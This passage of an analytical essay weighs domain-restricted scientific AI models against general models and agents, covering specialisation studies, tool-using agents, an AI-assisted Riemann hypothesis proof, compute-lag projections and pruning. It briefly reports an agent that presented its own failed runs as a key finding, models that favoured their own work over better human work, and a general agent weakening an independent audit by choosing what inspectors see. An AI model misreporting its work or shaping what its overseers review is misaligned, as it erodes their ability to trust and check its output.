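| BloombergGPT | About half its text | GPT-4 | Probably larger, trained to follow instructions |
| Med-PaLM 2 | All of PaLM 2's | GPT-4 | A new prompting method |
| o1-ioi | All of o1's | o3 | Newer, with much more compute |
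| 8B biology model | All of Llama 3.1's | Intern-S1-Pro | Much larger, with rewritten data |

These defeats matter to a company deciding whether to adapt last year's model or wait for the next one, but they provide almost no evidence about the compute multiplier.

### Tests that match size or compute

Several studies control for size by comparing medical models with the general models they were built from. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) found that only two of seven medical language models did significantly better than their base models on medical questions. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of medical research, only one pair of models differed significantly.

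Newer medical models look better. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested six of them on 30 benchmarks and found that medical training generally improved on the base model. They left out older medical models as badly outdated, so the contrast with 2024 may come from better methods, better base models or which models were tested.

*The interplay between domain specialization and model size* (Malaquias Junior, Pires and colleagues, 2025) compared models matched in compute as well as size. The researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and trained them further on Portuguese web pages. One version of each model was trained on one pass through 58 billion tokens of mixed text, and the others on seven passes through 8.4 billion tokens of legal, medical or accounting text. The specialised versions did better on professional exams in their field at every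 size, although the researchers had expected specialisation to help less as models grew. The mixed versions did better on general exams in Portuguese.

In law, the gap in scores between specialised and mixed models showed no clear trend with size. The smallest mixed model needed 1.6 times as much compute to reach its best score as the specialised model of the same size needed to reach its own, and the largest needed 4.3 times as much. Because the two models' best scores differed, the rise in this ratio doesn't by itself show that the specialists' advantage grew.

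Overfitting may explain part of the rising ratio. The smallest legal model reached its best score after four passes over the legal text, and the largest after one and a half. The mixed versions, which never repeated text, kept improving almost to the end of training at both sizes. A larger model can therefore look more efficient because it stops improving on a small dataset sooner, as in the earlier experiments on repeated data.

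*Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) also fixes total training compute. It describes training one model on mixed data, then splitting it into copies that each continue training on a different domain. With 2.7 billion parameters per copy and up to 300 billion training tokens, 64 domains gave the best results, although 4 or 16 sometimes came close. But 64 copies together have 64 times as many parameters as a single model, so the comparison does not hold total size fixed.

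All these models began with general training, so the studies mostly support finishing a model's training on the target field and can't show whether training should start there.

### Small specialists against frontier models

A small model adapted to one field can still compete with a much larger general model on some tasks. In tests by Warner and colleagues, Baichuan M2, a medical model with 32 billion parameters, had an average win rate of 0.476 on open-ended medical tasks, compared with 0.471 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of Google's leading models in late 2025. However, GPT-5.2 scored 0.639 on the same tasks, and Gemini did much better than Baichuan M2 on questions with a checkable answer.

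*LiveMedBench* (2026), a benchmark designed to keep test questions out of training data, is less favourable to specialist models. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2 percent, well above every medical model. MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, roughly matched the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both did poorly, scoring 5.9 and 6.4 percent.

The specialist's lead over general models is clearer on the biology benchmark. The 8-billion-parameter specialist that lost to Intern-S1-Pro averaged 39.2, while GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. Neither general model had the specialist's training on these tasks, though newer general models may do better without that training.

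Intern-S1-Pro's other results fit this explanation. It beat Gemini 3 Pro by wide margins on tasks involving molecules and biological sequences, but trailed it slightly on questions about microscope images and earth science. As with hospital notes, specialist training seems to help most when the task uses data that is rare on the web.

### Models trained only on one field's text

Developers have trained a few language models from scratch on one field's text, mostly in medicine. PubMedBERT, BioGPT and BioMedLM were trained on biomedical sources such as research papers. Nori and colleagues write that this approach had a clear advantage among early models, which they attribute to limited model size and computing power. Wu and colleagues cite models trained only on scientific or medical text that outperformed much larger general models in their field.

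The capacity account predicts this for small networks. But these specialized models stayed small while general models grew, so the general models' later lead can't show that a large restricted model would also have done worse.

Programming offers a closer comparison. According to Malaquias Junior and colleagues, Code Llama's developers found that continuing to train the general model Llama 2 on code worked better than training the same architecture on code from scratch. This is direct evidence that general pretraining can help a specialized model. It doesn't show that the improvement justified the extra training, because the adapted models had already been trained on 2 trillion tokens as Llama 2.

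Bloomberg had enough data for a much better test of training on financial text alone. Its 363 billion financial tokens could have supported a restricted model of about 18 billion parameters at Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. Wu and colleagues mixed financial and general text because they wanted one model to do well on both kinds of task. Training a second model on only the financial text, with the same architecture and compute as a model trained on the mixture, would have given a compute multiplier for finance.

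## General agents that use specialist scientific models as tools

Separate teams built AlphaFold, GenCast and UMA, each by training a network on data from one field. More recently, developers have given general language models access to specialist models like these, along with databases, a programming environment and sometimes laboratory software. The language model works as an agent: it chooses an action, then uses the result to choose the next one until the task is done. In 2025, for example, Stanford's Biomni gave a language model biomedical databases and analysis software, while Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve used language models to rewrite programs and automatic tests to score them.

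### One request, step by step

Suppose a biologist wants a small protein that attaches to protein A, which causes inflammation, but not to its harmless relative, protein B. An agent might work like this:

1. **Question.** The agent turns the request into something it can measure, such as a high predicted chance of binding to A and a low one for B.
2. **Literature.** It searches published papers and finds which part of A's surface differs most from B's.
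3. **Plan.** It decides to generate 200 candidates aimed at that part, predict how each would fit against A and B, and keep the best ten.
4. **Specialist model.** It writes a short command containing the amino acid sequences. A separate program runs the structure predictor and returns a file of atomic positions with confidence scores.
5. **Analysis.** It writes code to read the file, count the contacts between the two proteins and rank the candidates.
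6. **Revision.** If most candidates also bind to B, it changes the target area and repeats steps 3 to 5. The biologist then makes the best candidates in the laboratory.

The command in step 4 might be a few hundred tokens long. The thousands of atomic positions stay in a file that the language model never has to read in full, so the agent avoids the handicap of writing out numbers as text. The agent's parameters don't change during the exchange, so it learns nothing about protein folding and has the specialist's accuracy only while it has access to the specialist.

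General models have also begun to do some of the specialist models' work themselves. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab*, reports that OpenAI had GPT-6.2 design protein shapes. A laboratory made and tested 322 of the resulting proteins, and 35 (11 percent) attached to their targets. That success rate can be very useful, because a laboratory can discard the failures. But some targets are much easier to bind than others, so only a test of specialist design models on the same targets would show which kind of model is better at this task.

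### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, agents have an unusually reliable tool in Lean, a programming language for proofs whose checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. An agent calls the checker as it would a specialist model, by submitting code and reading the response, although the checker isn't an AI model.

Anthropic's work on the Riemann hypothesis shows how agents use such a tool. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how closely the number of primes up to a given size follows a simple formula. In an early attempt, Anthropic employees asked Claude to prove the hypothesis and encouraged it to try again when the first run failed. Claude didn't find a proof, but it improved a related bound. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), this took a day and a half, about 60 subagents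 directed by Claude, and 31 million output tokens, roughly the length of 200 long novels. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Levent Alpöge and Ralph Furman, examined the result, while a third employee worked with Claude on a version in Lean.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Mathematicians had already proved an analogous statement in which polynomials play the role of whole numbers. Stepanov's proof of that statement relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial is zero at the same point, which has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. Alpöge had seen how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then suggested imitating multiplicity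 with a long chain of operations called theta lifts. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or 1,000 when X is a million. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, starting on 6 October with a result that OpenAI had announced and ending on 16 November with a more general version of the hypothesis. Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge hasn't disclosed how much of Anthropic's infrastructure the work used, so the amount of computing power is unknown.

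The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to check by reading it in a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains how the two communities certified it by the next day. They confirmed that the formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that the proof is valid. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran some of the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which called several of the checkers (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). All 175,187 modules compiled without errors. If the agent had misreported a result, the other people running the same checks would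 probably have noticed.

People also did much of the work long before the proof began. The code depends on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems, where experts had already written and vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis.

OpenAI's release in October 2026 involved far more problems and, it seems, much less guidance on each. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that most problems got only a single prompt. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model attempted roughly 4,000 problems, and that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking compute. If each group answers one problem, the model made progress on about 9 percent of them. If the failures took as long as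 the successes, all the attempts together took about 12,000 hours.

Checking the manuscripts took further work. According to the Xena Project, about 45 percent of them came with code that a computer can check. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. Mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

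These are among the strongest results any AI system has produced, but neither includes a comparison with a model trained only on mathematics. A restricted model could use Lean just as well, since a proof checker contains no information about people. Developers could have given it the Riemann hypothesis without any English, because the statement already existed in Lean. But it would have been worse at following Alpöge's guidance and at using the mathematical literature, which is mostly written in ordinary language. Nobody knows how much computing power would make up for that.

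### The same models on a researcher's ordinary work

The research group Epoch AI gave leading models tasks from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics, planning experiments and drafting short articles. It tested six models on 11 tasks in October 2026 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders applied the standards they would use for an employee, and a score of 100 percent means that Epoch could safely hand over the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 percent.

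Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempts and miss the most important findings. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

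The score of zero slightly understates how useful the models are, because the test drops tasks once models can do them. Before publishing the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try. Still, these models lead on benchmarks, and a human would have had to correct everything they produced on the remaining tasks.

Results on AI research itself are also mixed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15 percent of that technique's gains, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. OpenAI reports better results on shorter tasks. Its agents reportedly completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, but failed 75 percent of complex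 coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*).

Part of the contrast with mathematics probably comes from how easy it is to check an answer. If each attempt has probability p of success and a checker recognises every success, the chance of at least one correct answer in n independent attempts is

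1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of being right, 500 independent attempts have a 99 percent chance of producing at least one right answer. Without a checker, an agent that picks one of its 500 answers at random still has only a 1 percent chance of being right. Attempts by the same model aren't actually independent, and all of them may fail if the problem is too hard. An agent can easily discard its mistakes with the proof checker Lean, but nothing similar exists for a research plan or a clear graphic. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the possibility that the ability behind the Riemann proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and code.

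### The composition argument

The composition argument is that comparisons of complete systems favour general agents, even when specialist models make better predictions within their fields. A general agent can call a specialist model and gain most of its accuracy, but a domain-restricted system that calls a general model is no longer restricted.

A simple calculation shows what it implies. Suppose a task requires one prediction from a specialist field, plus general work such as understanding the request and interpreting the answer. Let r be the chance that the agent does the general work correctly, and t the chance that it picks the right tool and reads its output properly. The specialist's prediction is correct with probability s, and the general model's own prediction with probability g. A human does the general work and operates the specialist correctly with probability h. If any mistake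 ruins the result, the chances of success are:

General model alone = r × g

General agent with specialist = r × t × s

Human with specialist = h × s

The table uses invented values of 0.9 for s, 0.6 for g and 0.9 for h. The earlier agent has r = 0.6 and t = 0.7, and the later one has r = 0.95 and t = 0.98.

| System | With the earlier agent | With the later agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist alone | 0 | 0 |
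| General model alone | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| General agent with specialist | 0.38 | 0.84 |
| Human with specialist | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The specialist scores zero alone because it can't interpret the request. Its deficit against the general agent grows from 0.38 to 0.84, even though it remains 0.3 better at the prediction itself. The deficit grows because the general agent improves at a different part of the task, and the compute multiplier for predictions in the field might not have changed. Anyone who compared only the complete systems would see the gap widen with each generation of agents and might wrongly blame the specialist's narrow training data.

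The specialist model's accuracy also cancels out when we compare the general agent with a human scientist who uses the same model. The agent does better if r × t is greater than h.

The composition argument is a good reason for a company that wants results to build general agents, but it only weakly supports the expectation that restricted models will disappear, because the agent in this example depends on one. Without the specialist model, the later agent's success rate would fall from 84 to 57 percent.

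### Bad tool calls, high costs and human help

Calling a specialist is worthwhile only if t × s is greater than g. With the values above, t must be more than two-thirds. An agent can fall below that by choosing a plausible but unsuitable model, such as a DNA model trained on microbes when the task is to find splice sites. The agent has to know enough about the field to avoid such a choice. Errors also compound over a series of calls. If t is 0.98, five calls in a row all succeed 90 percent of the time, but if t is 0.7, only 17 percent of the time.

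In Epoch's October test, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Even a perfectly accurate specialist model would not prevent this kind of mistake, because the error lies in how the agent set up the experiment and interpreted the output. In the November test, models also preferred their own work to better work by humans. If they treat a specialist model's predictions the same way, they may reject predictions that are more accurate than their own.

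Agents can be expensive too. Udinmwen reports that top researchers spend as much as $23,000 a day on coding agents. That may be worth paying when each step depends on the last, as in the search for a protein that binds to A but not B. For a routine job, such as predicting the structures of 10,000 known sequences, an ordinary program can call the specialist model repeatedly without a language model.

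The restricted system also has more options than the composition argument implies. It can use proof checkers, physics simulators, databases of measurements and other restricted models without learning anything about people. It lacks general reasoning, but a human scientist can supply that by choosing the question, running the model and interpreting the results.

Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of its answers, and did so more often when a request needed more expertise. More than half of the average scientist's messages concerned reading and writing, which a model trained only on molecular structures or weather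 records could not help with. A scientist who switched to such a model would therefore lose much everyday help, even if its predictions were better.

The safety proposals depend partly on whether a human or an AI agent does the general reasoning. Suppose a restricted model produces 1,000 designs for Kumar and Garrabrant's transit system, and a general agent chooses the ten that the inspectors will see. The inspectors' audit would no longer be independent, because the agent knows about them even though the restricted model doesn't. A human engineer could choose the ten designs without adding a second AI system, but would take much longer to compare them.

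## How a growing penalty would accumulate, and what could offset it

If a lab restricts its models to one science, the capability it loses over several generations depends partly on how fast training compute grows. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of four to six times.

Suppose two developers, one building a general model and the other a restricted scientific model, start with equal compute, and each gets g times as much every year. If the restricted model needs M times the compute to match the general one, its developer has to wait until its own budget has grown by that factor:

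lag in years = log M / log g

If g is 5, the lag is 1.4 years when M is 10 and 2.9 years when M is 100. Each doubling of M adds about five months.

### Three projections

If M is constant, the lag is constant too. A restricted model with an M of 10 would always match the general models of about 17 months earlier, however large both became.

Now suppose M = C^0.2, as in the earlier example with scaling exponents of 0.06 and 0.05, where C is compute relative to the budget at which the two models tie. If compute grows fivefold each year, M grows by a factor of 5^0.2, or about 1.4, each year. After t years C is g^t, so the lag is 0.2 × t years. In year 12, the restricted developer would match the general model from year 10.

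Under a hard data ceiling, the lag eventually becomes infinite. In the earlier example of a field with 10^11 tokens, the two models are equal at 1.2 × 10^21 operations. Once the general model passes 5.9 × 10^22, no amount of compute lets the restricted model match it. If compute grows fivefold a year, the general model goes from the first point to the second in only 2.4 years. Repeating the field's data would add about three years.

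The table shows the multiplier in each case, with the lag in brackets.

| Years from the start | Constant M | M = C^0.2 | Data ceiling, no repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 (1.4 years) | 1 (none) | 1 (none) |
| 2 | 10 (1.4 years) | 1.9 (0.4 years) | 15 (1.7 years) |
| 5 | 10 (1.4 years) | 5 (1.0 year) | No budget is enough |
| 10 | 10 (1.4 years) | 25 (2.0 years) | No budget is enough |

A constant M of 10 looks worst at first, but the growing penalty overtakes it after about seven years. A developer who compared penalties only at today's scale could easily pick the wrong field to restrict.

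These exponents are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a general and a restricted model on the same scientific test. If one exponent were 1.13 times the other, near the top of the typical range that Brandfonbrener and colleagues found between datasets, the lag would grow by 0.13 years each year. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured for Transformers and LSTMs, it would grow by 0.39 years each year. AI companies could probably make better estimates. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says he thinks these companies measure the value of new algorithms every few months, and urges them to publish the data. They could measure the value of general data in the same way.

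### Which sciences fit which projection

M is most likely to stay constant in a science where developers can generate data as fast as they can train on it, and where outside data gives no advantage that grows with scale. Formal mathematics, programming and simulations of well-understood physics are the best candidates. M might be below 1 in these fields, which would put the restricted model ahead.

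M would keep growing in a data-rich science if larger models benefited more and more from training on other fields. Molecular chemistry may be an example, since Wood and colleagues found that pooling data from several kinds of chemistry helped larger models more. But part of that trend probably arose because the different kinds of data competed less for capacity in larger models, and reduced competition can't push M above 1.

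The ceiling applies to sciences with slow or finite measurements, such as research on rare diseases, and may apply to much of biology. In a survey of 1,196 biology models, Epoch AI concludes that data availability and quality seem to limit progress more than compute does. A science can also change category when its data run out, with M going from constant to rapidly rising.

### Slower growth and unequal budgets

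Training compute may not keep growing fivefold a year. Part of the growth came from longer training runs, which Epoch AI expects to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027. Companies had been making runs about 1.4 times as long each year, and without that increase compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. Epoch AI also points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have expanded their compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can't do for long once they hold most of the supply. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year.

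A fixed penalty causes a longer lag when compute grows more slowly, because the restricted developer has to wait longer for the extra compute. If g fell to 2.5, an M of 10 would set that developer back 2.5 years instead of 1.4. If M = C^0.2, slower growth in compute also slows the growth of M, so the lag lengthens by 0.2 years a year at any steady g.

The assumption of equal budgets is harder to defend. According to Epoch AI, the largest training runs for biology models still use about 100 times less compute than frontier runs, although only a small share of the models have compute estimates. If compute grows fivefold a year, that difference alone puts biology models 2.9 years behind, before any penalty for restricting the data. If the general developer's compute grows fivefold a year and the restricted developer's only fourfold, the lag also lengthens by 0.16 years annually, even when M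 is constant. That is almost as much as under M = C^0.2, so the effect of a smaller budget could easily be mistaken for a scaling penalty.

### Cutting a narrow model out of a general one

A developer could avoid most of the lag by extracting a narrow model from a general one, for example by pruning or distillation. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher".

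Michaud and colleagues compared pruning and distillation with training from scratch. In one test, small networks had to recognise handwritten even digits with 97 percent accuracy. Pruning needed fewer training examples than the other two methods and could produce smaller networks. In another test, the researchers pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model from Meta, and retrained it on Python files. For a given model size and amount of Python, this gave a much lower loss than distillation or training from scratch. They call the result tentative, partly because they did not tune the training settings for each model size.

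Pruning was less effective at isolating a skill. After enough retraining, removing parts of the Llama model at random worked about as well as removing the parts that mattered least for Python. The model evidently had no separate set of Python neurons to keep. In small networks trained on the parity tasks described earlier, Michaud and colleagues tried to keep one composite task and remove another. The two tasks often shared neurons, so a little extra training could bring back some of the unwanted ability. Further training with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero fixed this in the small networks. However, the researchers did not test whether their pruned language models had lost any skills outside Python.

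Their comparison also leaves out the tokens used to train the general model. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) counted such tokens in *Small LLMs*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, removed about half its parameters and retrained it on another 50 billion. The table compares the resulting model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks with that of models of the same design trained from scratch.

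| What pruning removed | Pruned model | From scratch, 50 billion tokens | From scratch, 250 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers | 64.4% | 60.7% | 66.2% |
| Channels within layers | 66.3% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Individual weights | 68.1% | 61.6% | 67.2% |

Pruning beat training from scratch by a wide margin when the comparison left out the general model's training. When that training was included, training from scratch did better in the first two rows, though two other methods that remove large components still beat it by 1.4 and 0.6 points. Comparing at equal token counts also favors pruning, because the larger model uses more compute per token. For the models in the first two rows, the pruning route took about 1.6 times as much compute as training from scratch. All these models were trained on general web text, so the experiment measures the value of pruning but not of narrowing.

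Some skills are easier to separate. Martin, Bandarkar and Peng (2026), in *Extracting Small Translation Specialists from LLMs by Aggressively Pruning Experts*, pruned GPT-OSS-20B, a model whose layers each contain 32 subnetworks called experts. A router sends each token to four of them. Removing the half that contributed least during translation lowered a quality score only from 0.942 to 0.930 without retraining, and choosing experts this way worked far better than choosing at random. A more heavily pruned version with 4.2 billion parameters scored only 0.871 after retraining, compared with 0.945 for TranslateGemma, an adapted specialist of about the same size.

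Scientific reasoning may be harder to extract than translation. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examines a Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then distilled on about 94 billion tokens. After further fine-tuning, it kept 49 percent of the original model's score on school mathematics problems and 34 percent on programming problems. The paper presents this result as suggestive because the model was not part of its controlled experiments.

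For a company, extraction could shorten the lag to the time it takes to prune and retrain each new general model. It helps the safety proposals much less, because a pruned model starts from weights trained on human data and may keep some of what they encode about people. A distilled student starts from random weights and might inherit less, especially if it is trained only on the teacher's predictions about molecules. But those predictions still come from a model trained on human data, so the developer would have to test what had carried over.

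### Broader restrictions, more data and more attempts

A developer could widen the restricted domain to several sciences plus code and mathematics, instead of starting from a general model. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated which pairs of fields help a language model more together than their separate effects would suggest. The strongest pairs were code with science and code with mathematics, while mathematics and books had the clearest negative interaction. These estimates are encouraging for a STEM-only model, but they too are only correlations.

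Training the restricted model on more fields would help if the general model's advantage comes from structure that the sciences share, or if one science has too little data. It would also expose the model to more information about people. Programs contain comments and names that people chose, and scientific papers are written to persuade readers. Formal proofs and simulator output contain much less information about people, so a developer worried about this might add those first.

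Buying or measuring more field data postpones the ceiling. In the earlier example, at fivefold growth in compute, doubling the data delays it by about nine months, and ten times the data delays it by 2.6 years. Staying below the ceiling permanently would require the field's data to grow about 2.4-fold every year, and each doubling requires twice as much new data as the last. If the general model leads for some reason other than a data shortage, the extra data may not close the gap at all.

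The developer can also use more compute when running the model. Suppose a general model's designs work 3 percent of the time and a restricted model's work 1 percent of the time. If attempts are independent, the general model needs about 100 attempts for a 95 percent chance of at least one success, and the restricted model needs about 300. Tripling the attempts makes up the difference, as long as the successes are easy to identify.

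Run-time compute is becoming more plentiful. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that capacity for running AI agents grew much faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6-fold. The extra capacity lets developers of restricted models make more attempts, but general developers can do the same, so it helps a restricted model reach a fixed standard more than it helps the model catch a rival. Extra attempts also help less when a laboratory has to check each result. Scientists surveyed by Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) in *AI in Science* already reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses.

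### Whether "good enough" is enough

Defenders of restriction can reply that a scientific model only needs to be good enough for a particular use, even if it falls short of frontier models. A city that wants a transit plan, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's example, might accept a slightly less efficient design if its inspectors can trust their own judgement of it.

This reply is strongest when the task has a fixed threshold. Suppose general models first become good enough in year 5. The restricted model reaches the same level in year 6.4 with a constant M of 10, and in year 6 with M = C^0.2. Either delay may be acceptable. Under a data ceiling, the result depends on whether the threshold lies above or below the ceiling. A restricted model that can never match the frontier may still be accurate enough to use. In the earlier example, it was only 0.07 behind in loss when it could no longer match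 the general model.

For some scientific tasks, improving accuracy beyond a certain level has little benefit. Once a model predicts a protein's structure about as accurately as an experiment can measure it, further accuracy adds little for many uses. Similarly, a model that learns atomic forces from density functional theory gains little realism once its errors in reproducing those calculations are smaller than the errors in the calculations themselves.

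Competition is a harder test, because users may choose the stronger system. So far, scientists mostly use both kinds. Codreanu and colleagues, most of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind, combined their survey with 15 million Gemini interactions and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. They found that scientists use language models for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions and simulations, with little overlap. Abrishami reports in *LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* that 17 percent of biology preprints acknowledge using a language model, nearly as many as acknowledge specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

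Most users of these models therefore aren't looking for a weaker general assistant, and a restricted model can keep them while it makes the best predictions in its field. The evidence doesn't show what would happen if general models also made better predictions in that field. Scientists would then have little reason to keep the restricted model unless it were cheaper, faster or easier to trust. They might also undervalue its safety, since much of the harm from an unsafe system could fall on other people. A regulator or a large customer could still require the restricted model, but this would sacrifice some performance.

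In some uses, a model must match its rivals to be good enough. If two companies are searching for a drug against the same target and the first to patent it takes most of the reward, a lag of 1.4 years could make the slower model almost worthless, even though it would have found the drug eventually. Similarly, a model that defends software must keep up with attackers who use frontier models. Original discovery can also get harder over time, because general models may solve the easier problems first and leave harder ones for the restricted model. A developer who plans to rely on a model being good enough should therefore choose the task and the required score before training, and check whether a competitor's progress would raise that score.
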